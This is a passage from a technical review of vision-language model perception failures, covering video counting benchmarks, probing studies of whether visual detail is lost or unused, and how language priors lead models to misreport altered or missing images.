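In video, a model may also have to combine what it sees in different frames. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with 2,600 computer-generated five-second videos. Each shows 5 to 50 identical cubes or spheres on a white background. The objects stay still while the camera turns, and in 83% of the videos at least one object leaves the frame. The model receives ten frames and has to say how many objects there are.

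Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number of objects in 27.6% of the videos, the highest score among 16 models, and GPT-5.4 did so in 25.7%. Twenty people who saw the same ten frames per video for 104 of the videos averaged 90.8%, and their most common answer was correct for all 104. They had unlimited time and could step back and forth between frames, so their scores show that the objects can be counted, but the comparison with models doesn't control for effort.

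GPT-5.4's count was within 10% of the true number in 70.5% of the videos, and its average error was 1.7 objects. That would be accurate enough to estimate the size of a crowd, but not to check that a box of parts is complete.

A constant chance of error per object fits the human results much better than GPT-5.4's. People's accuracy fell gradually from about 99% with the smallest numbers of objects to 74% with 50, roughly what an error rate of about 0.6% per object would produce. GPT-5.4 got 95% of the videos with five objects right, which implies an error rate of about 1% per object. At that rate, it should have been right about 81% of the time with 20 objects, but it was right only 7% of the time. It may count small groups and estimate larger ones, which would also explain why its answers were so often close.

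Some smaller models seem to have barely counted at all. LLaVA-Video-7B came second, with 26.8%, but five numbers (10, 12, 20, 30 and 50) made up 80% of its answers. It was right for 95% of the videos with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, so a test with only those counts would have made it seem excellent at counting. It was right for none of the videos with 40 objects, because it never answered 40. Rewording the question changed its overall score, but it still got every 40-object video wrong.

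Chapus and colleagues found that the leading models had weaker preferences for certain numbers. GPT-5.4 gave the answer 39 unusually often and 30 unusually rarely. All 16 models had such preferences to some extent, while people's errors were spread almost evenly around the right answer.

### Following and counting actions

Counting actions, unlike counting still objects, requires a model to follow events. For *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?*, Pourreza, Dagli and colleagues (2025) collected 2,900 short clips in which people filmed something and asked about it aloud, for example how many times they had clapped. A person answered 87.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4o and 58.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap was among the widest for counting actions. Even a model that the researchers trained on the clips answered only 29.9%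 of the action-counting questions correctly.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The human baseline came from only one person, who answered 300 randomly chosen questions, of which only about 23 would have involved counting actions. GPT-4o received just four frames per clip, at half resolution. Someone can easily clap more than four times in five seconds, so some of the counting questions would have been impossible to answer from the frames alone.

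The study did find that video, unlike still images, poses the difficulty of knowing when to answer. For questions about counting actions, the right moment came on average 92% of the way through the clip, so an assistant that replies as soon as the user stops speaking may miss the last few actions. For the scores above, the researchers supplied the written question and cut the clip at the right moment. When software had to transcribe the question and choose the moment, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 60.1% to 53.7%.

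*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested how well models count repeated actions, using exercise videos cut into clips with an exact number of repetitions, from 1 to 20. An answer counted as close if it was off by no more than one. The strongest general-purpose model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, was close on 62.1% of clips with up to six repetitions, but on only 22.2% of those with 14 or more. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.9% to 4.9%. ESCounts, a program built specifically to count repetitions, was close on 65.6% of the longer clips. All seven general-purpose models were small and open, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would do.

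Missing frames explain some of this drop. Most of the models received 16 frames per clip, which is less than one per repetition at the highest counts. On clips with 20 repetitions, Cosmos-Reason2-8B's count was off by 14 on average with one frame per repetition, and by 4.6 with eight. But even with eight frames per repetition, it was less accurate on 20 repetitions than on five, where its count was off by 2.5 on average.

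Accumulated mistakes don't seem to fully explain why errors grow with the number of repetitions. The average error is already 2.5 on five repetitions, half the true count, and it less than doubles when the count quadruples. Part of the collapse also comes from the scoring, because being off by one is a 20% error on five repetitions but only a 5% error on 20. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also found that the models' internal numbers contained better information about the count than their answers did. The weak step may therefore be the last one, in which the model turns that information into an answer.

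## Is the visual detail lost, or present and unused?

Visual detail is sometimes lost and sometimes present but unused. When a small open model gives the wrong colour or material for an object, its internal numbers usually contain evidence for the right one. Findings are more mixed for tasks such as matching exact points between pictures. Researchers outside the companies that build leading models, such as GPT-6 Astra, cannot examine those models' internals.

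### Two explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a photograph shows a red traffic light and a model says it is green. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two causes. In a representation failure, the model's internal numbers never contained the needed fact, perhaps because the light filled only a few pixels. In a utilisation failure, the numbers contained the fact, but it did not affect the answer.

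The model answers "green" in both cases, so researchers cannot tell from the answer which failure occurred, but they should find different results when they look inside the model. In a representation failure, they should be unable to recover the red light from the internal numbers by any method, and training only the language model further should not help. Developers would need sharper images, smaller patches or a better vision encoder. In a utilisation failure, a separate program should be able to read the colour from the numbers, and steering the language model towards the right part of the image should sometimes correct the answer. A better encoder would do little good, because the language model already fails to use the detail it receives.

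### How a probe works

To find out whether a model's internal numbers contain a visual detail, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that receives those numbers instead of the image. They run many images with known answers through the model, leaving the model unchanged, and record its numbers at some layer. They train the probe on the numbers from some of the images and test it on the rest. If the probe identifies the colour of traffic lights in the test images much more accurately than guessing would, the numbers contain information about colour.

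Most probes are linear, meaning they only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Researchers keep them simple because they want to find out what information is already easy to read from the model, and a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself.

Even a simple probe can score well by using a shortcut. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes to predict properties of diagrams, such as the colour of the shape labelled A. In pilot tests, some probes were almost perfect because they output whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying the shape. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams with no shape A, for which the correct output was that the target was missing.

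A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe may rely on features that the model ignores or uses for something else. To test for use, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers and see whether its answer changes. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because a different probe might be able to read the information.

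### Estimating the share of utilisation failures

Veikherman and colleagues tested two open models with about seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 6,074 photographs from a dataset that labels each object's location and properties. The models had to choose an object's colour from 11 options, its material from 15 or its shape from five.

Their probe for colour works in four steps:

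1. It takes the visual tokens that cover the object.
2. At each layer of the language model, it applies the model's own output step to these tokens. This step normally picks the next word of an answer, and here it ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a patch of a red traffic light, "red" should rank above "green".
3. It calculates what share of the competing colour words rank below the right one, and averages this over the object's tokens. The result is one score per layer.
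4. A small classifier uses the scores from all the layers to decide whether the right colour is present.

A second probe checks whether the object's location can also be read from the numbers, and both probes have to succeed. In these models the image comes before the question, and tokens can only draw on what precedes them, so the visual tokens cannot have got the colour from the list of options. The best combined probe scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

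The researchers want to estimate μ, the share of a model's errors in which its internal numbers contained enough information for the right answer. The simplest estimate is the share of errors in which the probe gives the right answer, which is 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen.

These figures would be exact only if the probe never made mistakes, so the researchers also calculated bounds. They made two altered versions of each photograph. One adds noise to the object, which makes the evidence weaker, and the other blurs everything around the object, which makes it stand out. Write M = 1 when the probe finds the right answer and M = 0 when it does not, with M₋ for the noisy version and M₊ for the version with blurred surroundings. Among the model's errors,

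1 − P(M = 0) / P(M₋ = 0) ≤ μ ≤ P(M = 1) / P(M₊ = 1).

The lower bound matters most. It assumes that when a fact is missing, the probe finds nothing at a rate of at least *q*, its rate on the noisy photographs. If a share 1 − μ of the errors lack the fact, they alone produce empty results in at least *q*(1 − μ) of all errors. The total share of empty results, P(M = 0), must be at least that large, so μ ≥ 1 − P(M = 0)/*q*.

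For LLaVA, the probe did not detect the fact in 15.6% of errors. The published lower bound implies that *q* was about 69%, so at most 0.156/0.693, or 22.5%, of the errors could have lacked the fact, and at least 77.5% were utilisation failures. For Qwen, the probe did not detect the fact in 30.0% of errors and *q* was about 77%, so at most 39.0% lacked the fact and at least 61.0% were utilisation failures. The upper bound is less informative. Blurring the surroundings raised detection on LLaVA's errors only to 88.8%, which puts the upper bound at around 95%.

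### How far to trust the estimate

Nobody can check the assumption about *q* directly, because nobody knows which errors truly lack the fact. The assumption looks cautious, though, because the noisy objects were still recognisable, and the probe should fail more often when no trace of the fact remains. With enough noise to largely destroy the object, the probe found the "right" answer for only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors.

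If the assumption is wrong, and the probe finds nothing in only half of the errors where the fact is missing, the lower bound would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen. The claim that most errors are utilisation failures is therefore safer for LLaVA than for Qwen.

The estimates may also be somewhat high because the probe has an easier task than the model. The model has to pick one of 11 colours, while the probe only has to detect enough evidence for the right one, so it can succeed even when a wrong colour ranks higher.

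Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The researchers merged similar colour names, so "off white" became gray and "beige" became white. A model that calls an off-white wall white is therefore marked wrong. The probe could learn this convention from its training labels, but the model had no access to it. Such cases would count as utilisation failures even if the model had used the image correctly.

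An experiment by Veikherman and colleagues provides better evidence because it changed the models' behaviour. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the tokens they receive, and the experiment increased the weight on the object's visual tokens about sevenfold relative to everything else. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the right answer, but only 12% of those where it had not. The probe was evidently detecting something that the models could use.

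Still, about three-quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained, so looking in the wrong place can't be the whole explanation, unless the intervention was too crude to redirect the models properly. The intervention also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. It isn't a practical repair, because it only works if someone has already marked the object.

The estimates cover colour, material and shape, which a model can judge from a single object. According to the paper, counting would require a different kind of probe, one that separates the objects and avoids counting any twice. The estimates therefore don't show that 84% of miscounted forks are utilisation failures.

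### Matching points and styles

Other studies find unused information in different tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with their own vision encoders on six tasks that depend mainly on vision. One task is to identify which of four points corresponds to a reference point. The models often did no better than chance, although their encoders represented the information needed.

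Fu and colleagues then checked whether the information degrades as it passes through the model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder, so the information mostly survived. Adjusting the prompt helped a little. They conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the visual information it receives.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, looked at the visual information that a language model stores while it writes its answer. They used this stored information to answer questions directly, for example by checking which of two pictures had numbers most similar to those of a reference picture. They then counted how often the model was wrong although its stored information gave the right answer. Dividing that by the model's total errors gives the last column:

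| Task | Model wrong | Model wrong, stored information right | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the picture in the same art style | 46.2% | 33.3% | 72% |
| Find the most similar picture | 20.7% | 18.5% | 89% |
| Match a point on one object to another | 64.0% | 7.5% | 12% |

The first two tasks had only two options, so guessing would have been right on about half of the model's errors. Correcting roughly for this lowers the shares to about 44% for art style and 79% for similarity, which still leaves a lot of information unused.

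For matching points, by contrast, the share was 12%, which gives no sign that the model had the answer when it failed, since guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. This seems to conflict with the results of Fu and colleagues, whose tasks also included matching points. The two teams may have reached different results because they used different encoders or read the information in different ways. In Liu and colleagues' results, at least, the unused information concerns a picture's overall look more than exact locations within it.

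They also found that some of the stored visual information reduces accuracy. When they stopped the text tokens from drawing on certain image tokens in the last ten layers, accuracy on a test of whether objects were present rose from 78.1% to 81.2%. The encoder had not changed, so the improvement must have come from how the language model used the encoder's output.

### Does the answer change when the evidence disappears?

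*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether the model reacted when the visual evidence was removed. For each question, software located the relevant object and blurred it. If the question was whether there was a spoon in the picture, for example, it blurred the spoon. When the software could not find the object, it blurred the whole image.

Zhang measured the effect by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token before and after the blurring. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Zhang called a model insensitive to a question if the divergence was below 0.05. On a yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" could fall from 95% to about 85% and the model would still count as insensitive.

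Six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, were insensitive to between 40% and 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. Zhang then trained probes on every model's vision encoder, using 83 questions to which one of the models was insensitive. The probes could tell blurred pictures from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, but blurring changed the models' top answers in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang calls the difference between these figures the gap between the encoder and the language model.

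This is weaker evidence of utilisation failure than it looks. The probes detected whether the image was blurred, not the detail the question asked about. A blurred red bus is still a red bus, so a model may be right not to change its answer. Subtracting the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy is also misleading, because a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time. At the same rate of changed answers, that probe would produce a gap of about 40 to 50 percentage points, compared with the reported 66 to 71.

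The model did not reliably make more mistakes where it was less sensitive, either. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive and none wrong in the fifth where it was most sensitive. On MMVP, a test built from pictures that CLIP encodes similarly, it got 15% wrong where it was least sensitive and 25% wrong where it was most sensitive.

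Different models tended to leave the same evidence unused. Their rankings of the questions by sensitivity had an average correlation of 0.40. When Zhang blurred the whole image, Qwen3-VL-8B reacted on almost every question, with only 6% of 200 below the threshold. It was therefore using the pictures, but often not the part that the question was about. It may have inferred the spoon from the bowl next to it or from general knowledge.

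### Facts that are spread across the image

The distinction between lost and unused details is clearest when a detail is in one part of the image, like the colour of a traffic light. But the direction of an arrow between two shapes depends on where each shape is and which end of the line has the arrowhead. An encoder may record all three facts without recording the direction itself in any one patch.

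Yoshida and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B simple diagrams of five shapes connected by arrows. The model identified an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, but its direction only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Probes that read one image patch at a time from the vision encoder recovered the properties of single shapes well, but were much less successful with the arrows.

For most properties, the information became far easier to read at the words in the question that named the shapes. The language model had apparently gathered it from different parts of the image once the question specified what to look for. The arrow's direction was readable too, but the model's accuracy on it was still close to chance. A study that probed only the vision encoder might have attributed this failure to the encoder.

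Some of these signals may be weak. The researchers counted a probe as successful if it did better than chance, and on questions about whether a path led from one shape to another, the probe did only slightly better. They also reported the best result among many patches, which can exceed chance through luck. But when they damaged the internal numbers that the probes relied on, the model's predictions got worse for several properties. So the model was using some of the information, though not always successfully.

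Tartaglini and colleagues used scatter plots of up to 16 points to trace information through each stage of LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. Linear probes could read the points' coordinates from all three vision encoders with 100% accuracy, but all three models scored 0% when asked to count 16 points.

Inside the language model, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and did not recover. It stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was the only one of the three models that could still list the coordinates almost perfectly when there were many points. LLaMA-3.2 was in between. The probes' accuracy rose through its language model but never reached the encoder's level.

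When the researchers also gave the models the correct coordinates as text, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on the basic tasks, such as calculating the distance between two points. They could do most of the reasoning, so their main problem was reading the coordinates from the image. But the coordinates made all three models worse at questions about overall patterns in up to 128 points, such as whether two quantities were strongly correlated. People also find it hard to see a pattern in a long list of numbers.

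LLaVA-OneVision's encoder recorded the coordinates, so replacing it would not help, but they were no longer easy to read by the point where the language model had to use them. They may have been lost on the way or survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, so the problem doesn't clearly fit either category. In both cases, a fix would have to change the connection between the encoder and the language model, or train the two together.

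### Evidence that details do get lost

Some detail is certainly lost when software shrinks a photograph before the encoder processes it, and nothing later in the model can restore that detail.

Dividing an image into patches does not necessarily discard details smaller than a patch. A colour patch 14 pixels square consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 turns each patch into a list of 1,024, which could in principle preserve every pixel. But matching pictures with captions, the task CLIP was trained on, may not train the encoder to keep such details, because few captions mention, for example, which of two crossed forks is on top. A connector that then compresses hundreds of patches into a few dozen tokens leaves less room for them.

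Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked parts of the attention in three CLIP-based models and found that CLIP's output already contains information about meaning that the language model can readily use. That would help a model recognise a fork, but not necessarily tell where one fork ends and the next begins.

Training a multimodal model can also make its encoder worse. The developers of LLaVA-OneVision started with an existing encoder, SigLIP, and trained it further along with the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP with the output of the retrained version after the connector, and the original did better on all six tests. In a test of marking which part of a picture shows a named object, for example, the original scored 59.1 and the retrained version scored 51.1.

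Part of that difference came from information that was still present but harder to read. The language model received only the retrained encoder's output, yet its best internal visual representations scored 54.6 on the same test. It cannot have recovered details that were gone, so it must have made the remaining ones easier to read, perhaps with help from what it had learned about the object's name. But on three of the six tests, including this one, its best score stayed below the original SigLIP's.

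Low probe scores are the most common evidence that visual detail has been lost, but they can be badly misleading. In an October 2026 experiment, researchers showed models 3D objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked how many blocks there were of each colour. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Probes trained on about 80 objects recovered the complete answer for at most 3.5% of objects from any encoder tested, so the encoders appeared to have lost the counts.

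The researchers then used 800 objects to train better probes that could focus on particular patches. For 65.0% of objects, these probes recovered every count from the numbers that enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model. Accuracy was still rising as they added training objects, so the recoverable share may be higher. Further training of the language model alone, with the encoder unchanged, raised the model's own score to 68.6%. This is stronger evidence than any probe that the detail was present, because the model itself learned to use what its encoder already supplied.

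It is unclear whether the encoders keep other properties of the blocks, such as symmetry. Most of the small probes did little better than probes trained on shuffled answers at predicting whether an object's outline was symmetrical. The researchers did not repeat this test with more objects, so the encoders may have lost the symmetry, or the probes may again have had too few examples.

### Would the largest models fail in the same way?

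Most of these results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. Probing requires access to a model's internal activations, which the developers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 do not give to outside researchers. Those models may differ from the tested ones in their encoders, image sizes and training.

The balance between the two failures could also change as models improve, because each percentage is a share of the errors that remain. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, of which 80 are utilisation failures and 20 are representation failures. If its developers improve only the language model and eliminate 70 of the utilisation failures, 30 errors remain, and two-thirds of them are representation failures. Improving only the encoder would instead increase the share of utilisation failures. The 70% to 84% found in two small models may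 therefore not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

Outside researchers can still test these models by blurring everything in the image except the traffic light, which keeps exactly the same pixels. This is more informative than enlarging the light, which could help whether the detail was lost or unused, because it gives the encoder more pixels and also removes other objects that might distract the language model. When Veikherman and colleagues tried the blurring test on LLaVA, its error rate fell from 39.2% to 36.6%. The extra correct answers suggest that the details had already been available to the language model. However, the encoder mixes information between patches, so the blurring may also have made its output for the object clearer.

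## When does expectation replace what is in the picture?

Models are most likely to answer from expectation when an object is familiar and its unusual detail is small. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures of animals with an extra leg. The models counted the legs correctly 2% of the time, and 94% of their answers were the usual number. The best models of 2026 do much better on other tests with altered pictures, but leading models still misread a garbled word in a speech bubble as the ordinary word it resembled.

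### How a strong expectation outweighs weak evidence

The language prior is the answer a model would give from text and general knowledge, without the image. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with five legs, and a model has to decide whether it has four or five. Under Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its prior odds by the strength of the visual evidence.

If one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs, the odds before looking are 999 to 1 in favour of four. Suppose the fifth leg is partly in shadow, so the visual evidence favours five by only 50 to 1. The combined odds are 999 to 50, or about 20 to 1, in favour of four. The model would therefore give four legs a probability of about 95%, although the image alone favours five. Only visual evidence stronger than 999 to 1 would change its answer.

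A model's predictions draw on both the image and what it learned from text, so the same trade-off can arise even though the model doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

Relying on expectation works well for ordinary pictures. With evidence of this strength, a model that used only the image would be wrong about 20 dogs in 1,000, while a model that always answered "four" would be wrong about one. But if every dog in a test had five legs, the model that always answered "four" would score 0%, and the model that used only the image would score about 98%.

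Expectation also helps with summaries. A summary that calls a blurred stick on the birthday cake a candle will nearly always be right. But suppose the icing reads "Happy 7th birthday" and one of the seven candles has fallen off. A summary can leave out the number of candles. If a user asks how many are on the cake, the expected answer of seven is wrong because only six are left.

If the calculation is roughly right, expectation should matter more as the visual evidence gets weaker. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested this on six open models. They recoloured objects in photographs (making a banana purple, for example) and then removed the photographs' colour in steps. At each step they asked the models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" in a marked box.

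With the colour at full strength, the models usually reported the colour shown, doing so in 64% to 79% of pictures. Using the word "banana" in the question instead of "object" made them 6% to 12% less likely to report that colour. By the fourth step, the reduction had grown in five of the six models and ranged from 10% to 36%. The experiment probably understates the effect of expectation, because a model can recognise a banana by its shape even when the question uses the word "object".

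### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Models find it harder to notice an extra leg on an animal than a banana colored purple. Vo, Dang and colleagues made small changes to seven kinds of picture and asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has. All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17% on the altered ones. In 76% of cases, they gave the wrong answer the researchers predicted.

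| Change to the picture | Correct | Expected but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One leg added to an animal | 2% | 94% |
| A row or column added to or removed from a game board | 2% | 93% |
| A car or shoe logo changed, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6% | 93% |
| A star or stripe added to or removed from a flag | 9% | 89% |
| One cell changed in a patterned grid | 22% | 43% |
| A chess piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
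| Optical illusions, about half of them altered | 51% | 49% |

The optical illusions raise the average because they were yes-or-no questions, which a model would get right half the time by guessing. Without them, the average falls to 11%.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures does not show that the models could count, because the usual number was the correct answer. When they gave the usual number for altered pictures, they may have ignored what was in the picture, or they may have been unable to count and fallen back on that number.

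The evidence suggests that the models both relied on expectation and had trouble counting. When the researchers removed or replaced the backgrounds that helped to identify the subjects, correct answers rose from 17% to 38%, and wrong answers that gave the usual number fell from 76% to 35%. Expectation therefore caused many of the errors. But other wrong answers rose from 7% to 27%, so the models often miscounted even when they stopped giving the usual number.

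A probe of one small model, LLaVA-OneVision, gave a similar result. From the vision encoder's output, the probe could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time, yet the model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. Expectation seems to have contributed to the model's failure to use what its encoder had recorded, but it can't be the only reason. When the pictures showed four or five plain rectangles, where the model had no reason to expect either number, the probe was 99% accurate and the model only 66%.

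Expectation can also come from the image itself. The researchers drew the patterned grids from scratch, so no model could have read about them, yet 56% of the wrong answers about the odd cell were what the surrounding pattern would suggest.

In a later round, GPT-5 averaged 31% and Grok 4 averaged 18%. GPT-5 counted the altered chess sets correctly 85% of the time but the altered animals' legs only 5% of the time, so progress on one kind of familiar object did not carry over to another.

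### Small edits that change the answer

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of more recent models. It pairs each picture with a slightly edited copy, and the same question has a different correct answer for each. An edit might add a tiger's face to a cluttered scene or change a printed weight from 8 kg to 4 kg. The benchmark has 687 such pairs, three-quarters of them computer-generated.

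The researchers report pair accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which a model answers correctly for both pictures. They also report the collapse rate, which is how often a model gives the same answer to both pictures when it gets at least one right.

GPT-4o, from 2024, had a pair accuracy of 23.3% and a collapse rate of 50.6%. GPT-5.5 had a pair accuracy of 78.6% and a collapse rate of 5.8%, so these failures have become much rarer in the best models. But a model with a low collapse rate can still be inaccurate. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate of the 24 models, at 2.9%, but solved only 41.6% of the pairs. It usually changed its answer when the picture changed, but often to a wrong one.

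When a model repeats its answer after an image is edited, it may have relied on expectation or failed to detect the edit. Zhu and colleagues found that this collapse became less common when they made the edits more conspicuous, as either explanation would predict. They acknowledge that their test cannot separate the two.

A model's own earlier answer can also act as an expectation. In another experiment, the researchers showed both pictures in the same conversation, so that the model had already answered the question once when it received the edited picture:

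| Model | Both right, asked separately | Both right, same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 31.0% |

The effect varies a lot between models, and GPT-4o even improved. But with Qwen3.6-Plus, someone who has a corrected chart and wants to repeat a question would be safer uploading it in a new conversation.

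### Describing images that are not there

When a model receives no image, it can rely only on expectation. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 200 questions in 20 categories without telling the models. On average, the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. These details included car number plates and expiry dates.

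A model doesn't necessarily expect what is most common in the world. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images. "Normal" was among its most frequent answers, but it gave diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that this happens because image collections tend to contain pictures that somebody found noteworthy.

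Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for part of this. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its score. But random guessing among the four options would score 25%, and GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its accuracy above that level.

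GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. An ordinary blind control uses this same instruction, so it may underestimate how much a model can get from the text alone.

The main fault here is that the models did not report that the image was missing. Filling a gap with an expectation is different from using the expectation in place of what a clear picture shows. The researchers do not claim that models ignore images when they have them.

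### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace this fault to two features of training. One is that training may barely penalise a model for ignoring the image. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the extra loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) for the best possible model that ignores images is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q).

H measures how uncertain the answer is, given what follows the bar, so I is how much information the image adds once the question is known. If 999 of every 1,000 dogs in the training pictures have four legs, the image adds at most 0.011 bits of information about the number of legs. If red and green traffic lights are equally common, a clear image adds a full bit about a light's colour. Ignoring the image therefore loses almost 90 times as much information for the traffic light as for the dog.

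The other feature is that ordinary training includes no blank or mismatched images, so models never learn what to do with them. Ten open models given blank or wrong images answered as if the image were the right one between 45% and 88% of the time. Training on such images, with a refusal as the correct answer, cut this to between 3% and 18%. Training one model only to favour the right image over wrong ones had little effect, which suggests that the missing examples matter more than the weak penalty.

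Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The training also made one model refuse valid images, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four runs.

### Errors of sight and errors of knowledge

A plausible wrong answer can also come from a gap in what the model knows. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions that require both sight and knowledge, such as where an insect in a photograph comes from. They first removed every question that any of their four open models could answer from a blank image. They then sorted the models' answers in steps:

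1. They asked whether the picture showed the correct person, place or species, and asked the same about three wrong names. A model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as recognising the subject.
2. If the model recognised the subject, they checked its answer to the original question.
3. If that answer was wrong, they asked again with the subject's name in the question.

| Reason for failure | Famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
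|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Answered correctly only when given the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Answered wrongly even when given the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |

The figures are shares of all questions, given as ranges across the four models. In the largest group of failures, the models could not supply the fact even when they had the name, so these failures would remain even with perfect recognition. In one example, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but placed the species, which lives in Europe and Asia, in North America.

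The middle row is harder to interpret. A model may be able to confirm that a building is Mukden Palace but unable to come up with the name on its own. The test classifies this as a failure to recall a fact, although it would also be partly a failure of recognition. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore describe their labels as practical diagnoses, not proof of what caused each error.

With the five-legged dog, by contrast, the model's knowledge that dogs generally have four legs is correct. A model with less knowledge of dogs might have counted the legs in the picture more accurately.

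### Robots that ignore their instructions

Some models favour images over text. In their review, Xie and Alanwar find that models that answer questions tend to neglect the image, while models that control robots tend to neglect the instruction. Their own experiments suggest that which input a model neglects depends on how much each one adds during training.

One study tested OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model, on two sets of simulated tasks. In the first set, the same scene allowed ten different goals, so the model needed the instruction to know which one to pursue. In the second, each task had its own arrangement of objects, so the model could identify the task from the scene alone. The researchers then replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The model carried out the new instruction 97% of the time in the first set and at most 1% of the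 time in the second, where it nearly always did the task it associated with the scene.

This is the same problem as with the dog's legs, except that here the instruction is the input that adds little information. The problem is not inevitable, though. When the scene suggested a different task, another robot-control model, π0.5, followed the new instruction 28% of the time, but 42% of the time it completed neither the instructed task nor the one the scene suggested.

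The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers added a coloured square that identified the task to every training picture, which made the instruction redundant. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the trained model still followed the instruction 92% of the time. They think this was because the model could already use instructions and didn't need to learn what the square meant. Many question-answering models start from a language model already trained on text, which may give text a similar advantage over images.

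### People also see what they expect

Expectation affects human perception too. In the Stroop effect, fluent readers are slower to name the colour of green ink when it spells "red". People also tend to give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time, roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

Xie and Alanwar found a weaker version of this in models. They gave six models a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly about the position of a marker on a ruler. All six relied more on the picture when it was the more reliable source, but the increase was only 11% to 82% as steep as it should have been. Between 39% and 78% of answers copied the midpoint of the range given in the sentence.

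The comparison with people does not hold when there is no picture, since a person asked about a missing X-ray would normally ask for it, or when people have time to look. Vo, Dang and colleagues showed their animal pictures to 78 people. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time. Those who had two seconds were right 94% of the time and gave the usual number 5% of the time.

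The human test was easier in some ways. People chose from a list of answers, and half of their ten pictures were altered, so they could learn to look for extra legs, while the models answered each question separately. But warning the models did not close the gap. After seeing one normal and one five-legged animal, both correctly labelled, GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 25%, and o4-mini from 0.2% to 2%. When the researchers also described the labels as verified and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 61% and o4-mini 8%.

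## Do larger models, longer reasoning, tools or training close the gap?

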